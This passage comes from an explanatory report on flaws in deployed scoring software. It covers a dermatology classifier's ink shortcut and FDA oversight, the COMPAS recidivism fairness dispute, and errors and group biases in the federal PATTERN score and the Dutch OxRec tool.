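The warning is meant to change how doctors use the software, and it leaves the model as it was. This is reasonable, because a doctor can usually take the photograph before marking the skin. But it depends on every doctor remembering the warning, and FotoFinder lists a photograph with a visible tattoo among the misuses it expects. The software could reject or crop such photographs. It already traces the outline of each mole for other measurements, though FotoFinder warns that users can't rely on the outline being accurate.

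The advice on scale bars is less clear. The manual doesn't list them among the situations in which doctors should not use the score, and elsewhere it explains how to calibrate the software using a scale visible in the picture. It does say that doctors should treat scores with reservations after a manual calibration. A doctor could follow these instructions carefully without learning that some scale bars had made nearly every harmless mole look suspicious.

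FotoFinder also offers a heatmap that colours the areas that most affected the score. According to its *Moleanalyzer pro* page, the heatmap can reveal whether "artifacts may have influenced" the score. The 2019 study used similar maps to trace the false alarms to the ink, so a careful doctor might catch the problem with the heatmap. However, the feature works only with the online version, and it doesn't show what the score would have been without the ink.

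FotoFinder is more open in the manual about skin colour. It trained the model on people with skin types I to III, the lighter half of the scale used in *Gender Shades*, and tells doctors not to use the score on anyone with darker skin because nobody has assessed how well it works for them. This protects patients with darker skin from an untested score, but they also can't benefit from the product. Elsewhere, the manual describes the intended patients as people of any demographic background, which would mislead a buyer who read only that page.

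Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital have since tested the software on 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations* reports an AUC of 0.947. The software correctly identified 91.9% of the cancers and 87.8% of the harmless lesions. When the team photographed the same lesion again, rotated the camera or changed the zoom, the software's classification changed in about one of every 13 repeat photographs.

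That is a fairly good result for ordinary variation, some of which came from zoom levels other than the 20× that the 2024 manual requires. But a model can perform well on rotated photographs and still treat violet ink as a sign of cancer. The study didn't vary ink or scale bars, so it didn't re-test the earlier findings.

### Why outside tests are rare

Medical software is much harder to test than the three face classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested over the internet with photographs of politicians. To get a score from Moleanalyzer pro, a researcher needs a paid plan or licence and photographs at the right magnification. The researcher also needs to know which lesions are cancer. At Heidelberg, a laboratory examined tissue from every malignant lesion, while experts had to agree that the others were harmless and monitor them for at least a year.

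A hospital that already uses the software has the patients, the records and the licence, so it is best placed to test it. But a test at one hospital might miss a shortcut that gives correct answers there, as Zech and colleagues' figures show. To catch such shortcuts, hospitals would have to share images or run the same test at several sites, and both take money and staff time that don't directly help their current patients.

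Some researchers are trying to make checking routine. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a dashboard that assesses how FDA-approved AI software performs in real clinics. It cites earlier criticism that vendors seeking approval rely too much on old records from a single site, and that nobody monitors the products well enough afterwards. This is a serious gap because single-site studies are the most likely to miss shortcuts.

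### What regulators require before a sale

Imaging software doesn't qualify for the US exemption for decision support, so it normally needs the FDA's permission. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,059 radiology products among the 1,357 AI devices in its title. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the vendor has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't have to test it on new patients first.

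Clearing a product by comparing it with an established one saves time and money when the new product really is a small variation. But the older product may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of approvals can rest on little clinical evidence. Two programs can also have the same purpose and similar accuracy but rely on different signals. If one has learned to recognise cancer and the other has learned to recognise ink in the photographs, testing both on images like those in their training data may not reveal the difference.

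The FDA can add requirements, known as special controls, for a particular type of product. In March 2026, it issued an order setting these controls for software that helps trained physicians diagnose skin lesions (FDA, 2026). The order took effect in April, so it is too early to know whether it will make vendors look for shortcuts like the ones in Moleanalyzer pro.

Repairs raise another problem, because a changed model is no longer quite the product the FDA reviewed. A law passed in 2022 lets a vendor submit a plan for future updates, including how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the vendor can make those updates without a new application each time, which in principle lets it fix a published flaw sooner.

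Whether the plan helps with a shortcut depends on its tests. Suppose a vendor promises to release an update only if its accuracy on the original test data doesn't fall. An update that balanced the hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did, would fail that test even if it worked better everywhere else. A plan that required fresh data from several hospitals would be more expensive to follow but would make it much easier to recognise a real fix.

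### Recalls

A recall is the most visible sign that a vendor has acted on a flaw in a product already on sale. Under US law, a device recall can mean correcting the product where it is or removing it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for recalls of 950 AI devices, including non-imaging products. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. They counted a recall separately for each device it covered, so one fault could add several recalls to the total.

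Of those recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device.

This fits the idea that better testing before sale would catch more faults, but doesn't prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units, hear about more faults and have more staff to handle a recall, so a high recall rate could partly reflect better monitoring.

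*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Vendors had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, including 30 of the 692 radiology products. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other differences, devices whose documents didn't say whether there had been a study had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the uncertainty range included no increase.

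Many recalls seem to have little to do with the AI. In Ren and colleagues' data, vendors recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner recalled for a faulty cable or an overheating part would count in both studies even if its model worked perfectly.

Neither study reports how many recalls followed a published finding or how many concerned a shortcut, and there may be very few of either. A doctor who removes a harmless mole after a high score will probably see an ordinary false alarm and have no reason to report a malfunction. Researchers exposed the pattern only by comparing photographs of the same moles with and without ink. Vendors may also repair a shortcut in a routine update, which Lee and colleagues counted only if the company had labelled it a recall.

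Even an announced recall can take years to finish. When Lee and colleagues checked in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

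## The COMPAS recidivism score

COMPAS is commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. American judges have used its scores when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. For *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in a Florida county. Among those with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted new arrests equally well for both groups. The figures largely supported both sides, and researchers proved that an imperfect score can't meet both standards of fairness when the groups have different arrest rates. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court required warnings about the scores but let judges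 keep using them. Northpointe, now called equivant, was still selling COMPAS in 2024.

### What the scores are for

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its questionnaire draws on a person's criminal record and an interview, with questions about friends' drug use, fights at school and whether a parent ever went to prison. None of the questions is about race. In Broward County, Florida, the software gave each defendant scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new crime, a violent crime and a missed court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A separate part of the assessment covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction.

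Northpointe (2011) described COMPAS as a tool for deciding where to place offenders, how to supervise them and how to manage their cases. Some jurisdictions used it more widely. Broward County's sheriff adopted the scores in 2008 instead of building another jail, and gave them to judges deciding on pretrial release. Wisconsin introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the reports judges read before sentencing. Judges in nearly all of New York's counties also saw the assessments at sentencing.

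Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man, was convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS score for violent crime and gave him two years in state prison. When Zilly appealed, Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe and created the score, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

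### ProPublica's test in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* starts from the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, which the reporters obtained through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people with pretrial assessments and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide, and excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

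The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, who made up 85% of the total.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
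| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the software labelled low risk. COMPAS was much more likely to give that label to white reoffenders than to Black ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it was much more likely to flag Black defendants as a risk than white ones.

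It is less clear how much extra jail time this caused. Angwin and colleagues found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but those people may also have been less able to pay bail. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of Broward's release hearings, said he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued in a 37-page rebuttal that COMPAS was equally predictive for Black and white defendants, and that the pattern of errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. The last row of the table largely supports the company, since a higher-risk label was right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white ones.

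Northpointe also dismissed the error rates as of no practical use to people who work in criminal justice. This is partly reasonable, because a judge doesn't know whether a defendant will reoffend and so needs to know how often people with that score do. But a defendant who won't reoffend has good reason to ask how likely the software is to label such a person dangerous. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could look unbiased to the sentencing judge and biased to the defendant.

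ProPublica mixed up these two measures in its response. It wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants had the wrong label, compared with 23% of white defendants. But those are the shares of people with *no new arrest* who were labeled higher-risk. Among people labeled higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers unconnected with the company, reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and found no racial bias in the predictions. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, they should have reoffended less often than white defendants with the same label, but they reoffended slightly more often.

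| Label | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of ProPublica's claim, that the software rated Black defendants as more dangerous than their later arrest records justified. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. But COMPAS also uses other factors, such as education and employment, which may explain the difference. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that leaving out factors linked to race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

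Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scores for people under supervision after their cases had ended, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a better criticism of Broward County than of ProPublica, which tested the scores on the people the county was using them for.

### Why both sides could be right

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV the positive predictive value.

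1. The people who reoffend and have a higher-risk label make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For every correct higher-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying this by the first quantity gives the share of the whole group with a wrong higher-risk label.
3. Everyone with a wrong higher-risk label belongs to the 1 − *p* who don't reoffend. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate, FPR.

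The result is:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain the Broward figures. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *p* / (1 − *p*) | 0.51 / 0.49 = 1.04 | 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.69 |
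| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate (the product) | 44% | 23% |

If COMPAS had had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 42% and 26%, only because the arrest rates differed. The actual gap was wider mainly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders, which is also to be expected when the same cut-off is applied to a group with higher scores.

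Chouldechova concludes that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score with the same positive predictive value for both must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. A developer who kept the predictive values equal could move the imbalance from one kind of error to the other but could not remove it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

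- The scores are well calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those situations is nearly true. The theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition, so a court could not avoid the conflict by abandoning the software.

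Neither proof shows that the gap had to be as large as it was in Broward. If COMPAS had a PPV of 90% and caught 90% of reoffenders in both groups, the equation would give false positive rates of about 10% and 6%. A much more accurate score would therefore have wrongly flagged far fewer people of either race.

The proofs also take the arrest records as given. Arrests aren't the same as crimes, and some people commit crimes without getting caught. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the data exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and a score can predict arrests accurately but reoffending poorly. Optum's cost label had a similar weakness, but Obermeyer and colleagues could check Optum's scores against blood tests. Courts have no comparable independent record of who committed a crime.

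### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Three years after ProPublica's story, the economist Barenstein found an error in its dataset (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). ProPublica had required two years of follow-up only for people who had not reoffended. If two people received scores in October 2014 and only one was arrested again the next year, the dataset kept that person and dropped the other.

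This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should not have been there. Without them, the share of people who reoffended within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The mistake doesn't affect ProPublica's main finding. A false positive rate depends only on people who don't reoffend, and the dataset selected those people correctly. Barenstein found that the false negative rate barely changed either.

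ProPublica's mistake made COMPAS's higher-risk label look more reliable than it was. If the false negative rate stayed the same, correcting the mistake would lower the positive predictive value (the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffended) from 61% to about 52% for all defendants. Northpointe had used this measure to defend COMPAS.

The explanation for the unequal errors probably still holds too. If the correction removed the same proportion of reoffenders from each group, the reoffending rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, lower than the original figures but still far apart.

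Barenstein thinks this dataset may be the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Flores and colleagues and Chouldechova both relied on it, so their agreement about the reoffending rates is not independent confirmation. An independent test would need data on new defendants, preferably from another county.

### The test against untrained people

In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid questioned whether COMPAS was worth using at all. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, published in *Science Advances*, they asked people recruited online, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice, to read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend. These people were about as accurate as COMPAS, and so was a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

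equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called the article's description of COMPAS "highly misleading". Dressel and Farid had written that the software used 137 inputs, and the company said that most of those concerned a person's needs and did not affect the risk score. This corrects a factual point but doesn't help the company much. If the score uses only a few inputs, it is less surprising that two of them can do the same job.

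The company also objected, with more reason, that Dressel and Farid had not validated their formula externally. The formula had the advantage of being fitted to Broward's own records. But any county could gain the same advantage by fitting a formula to its own records, at little cost and without keeping anything secret from defendants.

The result also challenges the claim by Flores and colleagues that it was "no longer up for debate" that statistical tools predict better than professional judgement alone. It doesn't refute that claim, because the participants were not judges. They read brief, uniform summaries of relevant facts, while a judge in a busy courtroom may be swayed by a defendant's manner or clothes.

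If a long questionnaire adds almost nothing to age and criminal record, COMPAS may have been close to the limit of what such information can predict, and Northpointe probably had little room to improve it. This is the most important implication for the dispute over race, because greater accuracy is the only technical change that could reduce false positives for everyone without missing more reoffenders.

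### The warnings ordered in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

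He appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret. He also objected to being judged by the behaviour of a group and to the score's use of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016, but limited how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community.

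Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and give five warnings:

- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
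- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's story can't have started the case, since the court heard the arguments in April and the story came out in late May. The story probably influenced the third warning, since the court cited ProPublica's figures and noted that Northpointe disputed them. But the court also cited earlier research that raised similar concerns, so it might have included the warning anyway.

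The Loomis case gives reason to doubt that such warnings work. Loomis's report already said that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still asked the judge to consider the score in sentencing, and the judge mentioned it when refusing probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The judge in Zilly's case had concluded that the score did change the sentence he gave, but few judges can know exactly how much a score influenced them.

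Permitted and forbidden uses of the score are also hard to separate. A judge may consider it when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision but may not use it to decide whether that person goes to prison, and in practice these can be the same decision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges could "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority had used the words interchangeably.

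A judge who reads the warning about race still doesn't know from it what to do with a particular score. Lowering every Black defendant's score would make the scores less accurate by the standard Northpointe defended. The warning about the missing Wisconsin study is more practical, because the state could do the study. The court said the warnings should change as new evidence appeared.

equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presented the ruling as a victory, under a headline saying that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. That is accurate, although the limits were just as much a part of the decision. Courts elsewhere did not abandon the product either. The State Bar of Michigan's website carries a manual from February 2017, *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), on using it in presentence reports.

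### Whether anyone could have fixed it

Broward could have reduced false alarms without changing the software by counting only scores of 8 or more as higher risk. Flores and colleagues calculated the error rates at both cut-offs, using a slightly smaller sample than ProPublica's.

| Scores counted as higher risk | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
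|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| 8 to 10 | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

The higher cut-off narrows the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 9. But Black defendants who don't reoffend become nearly three times as likely as white ones to get the label, up from about twice as likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on which comparison matters more. The software would also miss most reoffenders of both races. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, and many officials would therefore reject the higher cut-off.

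Separate cut-offs for each race could equalise the false positive rates. If the cut-off for white defendants were 5, a cut-off somewhere between 5 and 8 for Black defendants would bring their rate close to 22%. But a white defendant with a score of 5 would then be labelled higher-risk, while a Black defendant with the same score, and much the same chance of a new arrest, would not. Courts that did this would probably face a constitutional challenge.

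Changing what happens after a high score is more promising. Chouldechova analyzes harm in systems that treat high-risk people more harshly. If a high score instead leads to help with addiction or finding work, a false positive may waste money but doesn't keep anyone in jail. Wisconsin's limits are a step toward this kind of use, which is also closer to what Northpointe originally intended for the product.

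No technical fix for the racial gap could have satisfied both sides, so the argument over fairness probably didn't prevent one. But it gave Northpointe a respectable reason to leave the product unchanged, and it drew attention away from a flaw that was much simpler to fix.

That flaw was that a high score meant a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. In Broward, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe had defended COMPAS on race by the standard that a score should mean the same thing for each group, and COMPAS failed that standard for sex. ProPublica reported that the company already offered a version designed for women, but Broward didn't use it. Switching versions would not have required anyone to choose between definitions of fairness. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that taking account of sex makes such scores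 more accurate.

The focus on Black and white defendants also left out other groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and presented evidence that COMPAS had a disparate impact on them. It also warned that risk tools developed mainly on white people may not work as well for minorities. A county can check for this by comparing scores with later arrests in each group and can recalibrate the scores if they don't match.

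Equivant may have changed the software since. In 2024, equivant's *Research, IRR, Norming, and Validation Studies* listed both a standard COMPAS and a COMPAS-R, and the company offered to validate them for individual agencies. A second version doesn't show that equivant was responding to ProPublica, or that the new scores treat any group differently. To test for a difference, researchers would need COMPAS-R scores and at least two years of later arrest records, with the same follow-up period for everyone.

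## Recidivism scores that governments run themselves

PATTERN is a score that helps decide which American federal prisoners can earn early release. The Justice Department owns it, can change the formula, and by law must test it every year and publish the results. The first review found mistakes that had put about 5,500 prisoners on the wrong side of the most important cut-off, and the department corrected the mistakes. Later reviews showed that the main score overstates the risk of Black prisoners compared with white ones, and that flaw has grown. The Dutch probation service did not test its own score, OxRec, in this way, and faulty software stayed in use for about seven years before inspectors noticed.

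### How PATTERN works

The Federal Bureau of Prisons gives everyone in its custody two PATTERN scores. One predicts general recidivism, meaning any new arrest (apart from most traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years of release. The other predicts an arrest for violence. Both scores have separate versions for men and women.

Each score is a sum of points. The developers used a machine learning method called boosted regression to choose the items and their weights. On the current general score for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal record adds as many as 40, and completing 11 or more prison courses subtracts 12.

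A hypothetical 35-year-old man (21 points) has a fairly long record (24), a high school diploma (−2), an untreated drug problem (0) and no history of violence, escape or misconduct. His total of 43 puts him at medium risk. Completing two courses would lower it to 37, which is low risk.

The bureau uses the higher of a prisoner's two risk levels. Prisoners without a disqualifying offence can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five days. Over a year of full participation, that comes to about 120 days at medium risk and 180 at low risk.

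### The draft and the duty to review it

The First Step Act of 2018 created this system. It requires the attorney general to review and validate the score annually and publish the results. Each review must check whether similarly rated prisoners from different demographic groups reoffend at different rates, and the Act says any disparities should be "reduced to the greatest extent possible".

The U.S. Department of Justice published a draft of PATTERN in July 2019, before scoring anyone, and asked for comments. In the department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), officials described the responses as "various and, at times, competing views". The department dropped two items that people believed made racial disparities worse: age at first arrest, and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. It also added the time since a prisoner's last misconduct, which gave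 prisoners another way to lower their scores.

These changes barely reduced accuracy. The AUC of the men's general score fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The bureau began using the revised score, version 1.2, in January 2020.

### The errors in version 1.2

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the annual reviews. They soon found mistakes, which the institute reported in its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

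Some of the errors were in the published points and cut-offs. For example, a criminal record added twice as many points to the women's violence score as the developers had intended. Other errors were in the data used to set the weights. The developers had counted people who took part in a course as having completed it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate programme.

When the consultants corrected the data and repeated the analysis, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They then rescored all 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020. Of these, 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the line between low and medium risk. The old version had rated 2,893 of them too high and 2,585 too low.

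The agency at first said the bureau would reassess all 14,170 people whose risk level had changed in any way. It then cut the number to the 1,745 people affected by the errors in the published points and cut-offs, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. Those weights took effect in April 2022, 15 months after the review came out.

The agency argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the COVID-19 pandemic had interrupted the programmes. But the bureau also used PATTERN as one factor in deciding who could move to home confinement during the pandemic, so a wrong rating may have kept some people in prison while the virus was spreading there.

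The consultants found the mistakes by examining the developers' code and data. A study like ProPublica's, based on scores and arrest records, would probably have missed them, because the faulty version still ranked people well (AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79) and the corrected version did no better.

Prison staff had also made mistakes adding up the points by hand. The National Institute of Justice reported in its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) that more than 20% of people in custody, at least 26,000, had a different risk level on file from the one a computer calculated. That was far more people than the errors in the formula affected. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

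### The new cut-offs of 2022

When the attorney general adopted the corrected formula, version 1.3, in April 2022, he also changed the cut-offs for the general scores. The minimum score for medium risk rose from 33 to 40 points for men and from 35 to 39 for women. Under the old cut-offs, the invented prisoner would still have been at medium risk after his two courses.

The reviews show the effect of the new cut-offs because the consultants applied version 1.3 to people released before and after 2018 but used the new cut-offs only for the later groups. The table gives the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed for the men's general score, counting medium and high ratings as higher risk.

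| Men | False positives, 2017 releases, old cut-offs | False positives, 2019 releases, new cut-offs | Missed cases, 2017 releases, old cut-offs | Missed cases, 2019 releases, new cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24% | 19% | 28% | 37% |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 14% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 23% | 25% | 39% |
| Native American | 63% | 41% | 15% | 25% |
| Asian | 18% | 12% | 39% | 37% |

As usual with a higher threshold, false positives fell in every group, and missed cases rose in every group except Asian men. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white men narrowed from 26 percentage points to 22, but Black men who did not reoffend were still about twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating as white men who did not.

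The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) quotes the department's acknowledgement that the new cut-offs "will not directly correct" the racial differences in prediction. The new cut-offs did make more people eligible for the extra credits, including a larger proportion of minority prisoners.

### The latest results

The most recent revalidation is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The AUCs of the four scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. Among men, 10% of those rated minimum risk on the general score reoffended within three years, compared with 31% of those rated low risk, 59% of those rated medium risk and 78% of those rated high risk.

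The violence scores are much less reliable for individual decisions. Only 32% of the men rated medium or high were later arrested for violence. The women's score missed 76% of the women who were later arrested for violence, but its results are less certain because there were only 285 such women.

The most serious remaining flaw is that the same general score corresponds to different reoffending rates for different groups. The next table compares each group with white people of the same sex and score. A figure of −6.6 means the group's reoffending rate was 6.6 percentage points lower, so PATTERN overstated its risk relative to white people. A positive figure means PATTERN understated it. The years are fiscal years, which end in September.

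| Group | 2014–15 releases | 2016 releases | 2017 releases | 2019 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

For Black men, the difference was not statistically significant at first but grew with each group of releases. On the violence score, the error was in the opposite direction, with Black men arrested for violence about 5 percentage points more often than white men with the same score.

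These averages also understate the problem at the original cutoff between low and medium risk, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 who scored exactly at that cutoff, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

The conflict between fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute doesn't explain this flaw, because a score can mean the same thing for every group even if the groups' arrest rates differ.

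### Why the group differences persisted

The consultants found similar differences in version 1.2, so correcting the formula had neither caused nor solved them. Changes in arrest rates may partly explain the growing error for Black men. Missing records are a plausible cause of the differences for Native Americans. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system, so some people's criminal records may look shorter than they are.

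The consultants tried to find the items that contributed most to the differences and adjust their points. This helped with some comparisons, but a change that corrected the score for one group could make it worse for another. To equalise the women's general scores for 2014–15 releases, the bureau would have had to subtract about 6 points from every Black woman's score and add about 16 to every Native American woman's. This would invite a constitutional challenge, as would separate COMPAS cut-offs for each race, and some Native American women would lose credits because their scores would rise.

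Another option is to predict new convictions instead of arrests, as people the agency consulted in 2022 suggested. This could help if police arrest some groups more readily on weak evidence. In September 2023, the bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the conviction data, but a year later the agency still did not know when the data would be available.

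The law has done much more to expose this flaw than to remove it. The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" sets no target or deadline, so the department can comply by continuing to study the problem.

The gaps between reviews have also grown, from 11 months to 15 and then 17. In January 2026, 17 months after the fourth review, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no newer revalidation of PATTERN.

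The missing fifth review would be the first test of PATTERN in actual use. Everyone covered by the first four had left prison before the bureau started using it, so the consultants had to work out what their scores would have been. The fifth was due to cover people released in the year to September 2020, some of whom may have gone home earlier because of their scores. However, the pandemic would make the results harder to interpret.

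### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending from details such as age, sex and criminal record. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025 and published its findings in early 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms").

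The inspectors found three faults in the software and concluded that OxRec had not made correct predictions at any time since its introduction. One problem was that someone had swapped formulas, according to the press release, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026). Using computer simulations, the inspectors estimated that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category if the software had worked as intended. (The press release rounds this up to about a quarter.)

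In most of those cases, the faults put people in a lower risk category than the correct formula would have. The inspectorate did not examine how far this changed the probation service's advice or the courts' decisions.

OxRec's formula was public and fairly simple, but this did not help anyone find the faults because they were in the software that applied it. PATTERN's reviewers had caught similar mistakes within a year of its introduction because they had the code and a duty to check it. The Dutch service had no clear policy for validating its algorithms.

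The service had also received a warning in 2020, when Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, published an article arguing that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or prevent it. The inspectors later confirmed that two of the inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, could disadvantage people with a migration background. A thorough test in response to the article might also have uncovered the software faults five years earlier, although Van Dijck's criticism did not concern them.

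Officers were supposed to use the score only to support their own judgement. But the service had not taught them enough about OxRec to recognise when a result might be unreliable, and an internal podcast told them that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin.

The inspectorate told the service's managers about the faults in July 2025, and they began correcting the software. The inspectorate thought the service should fix the faults as soon as possible or suspend OxRec, but the service said that stopping would seriously disrupt its work. The Dutch justice ministry told parliament that the service had eventually paused OxRec after consulting prosecutors, the courts and the prison service.

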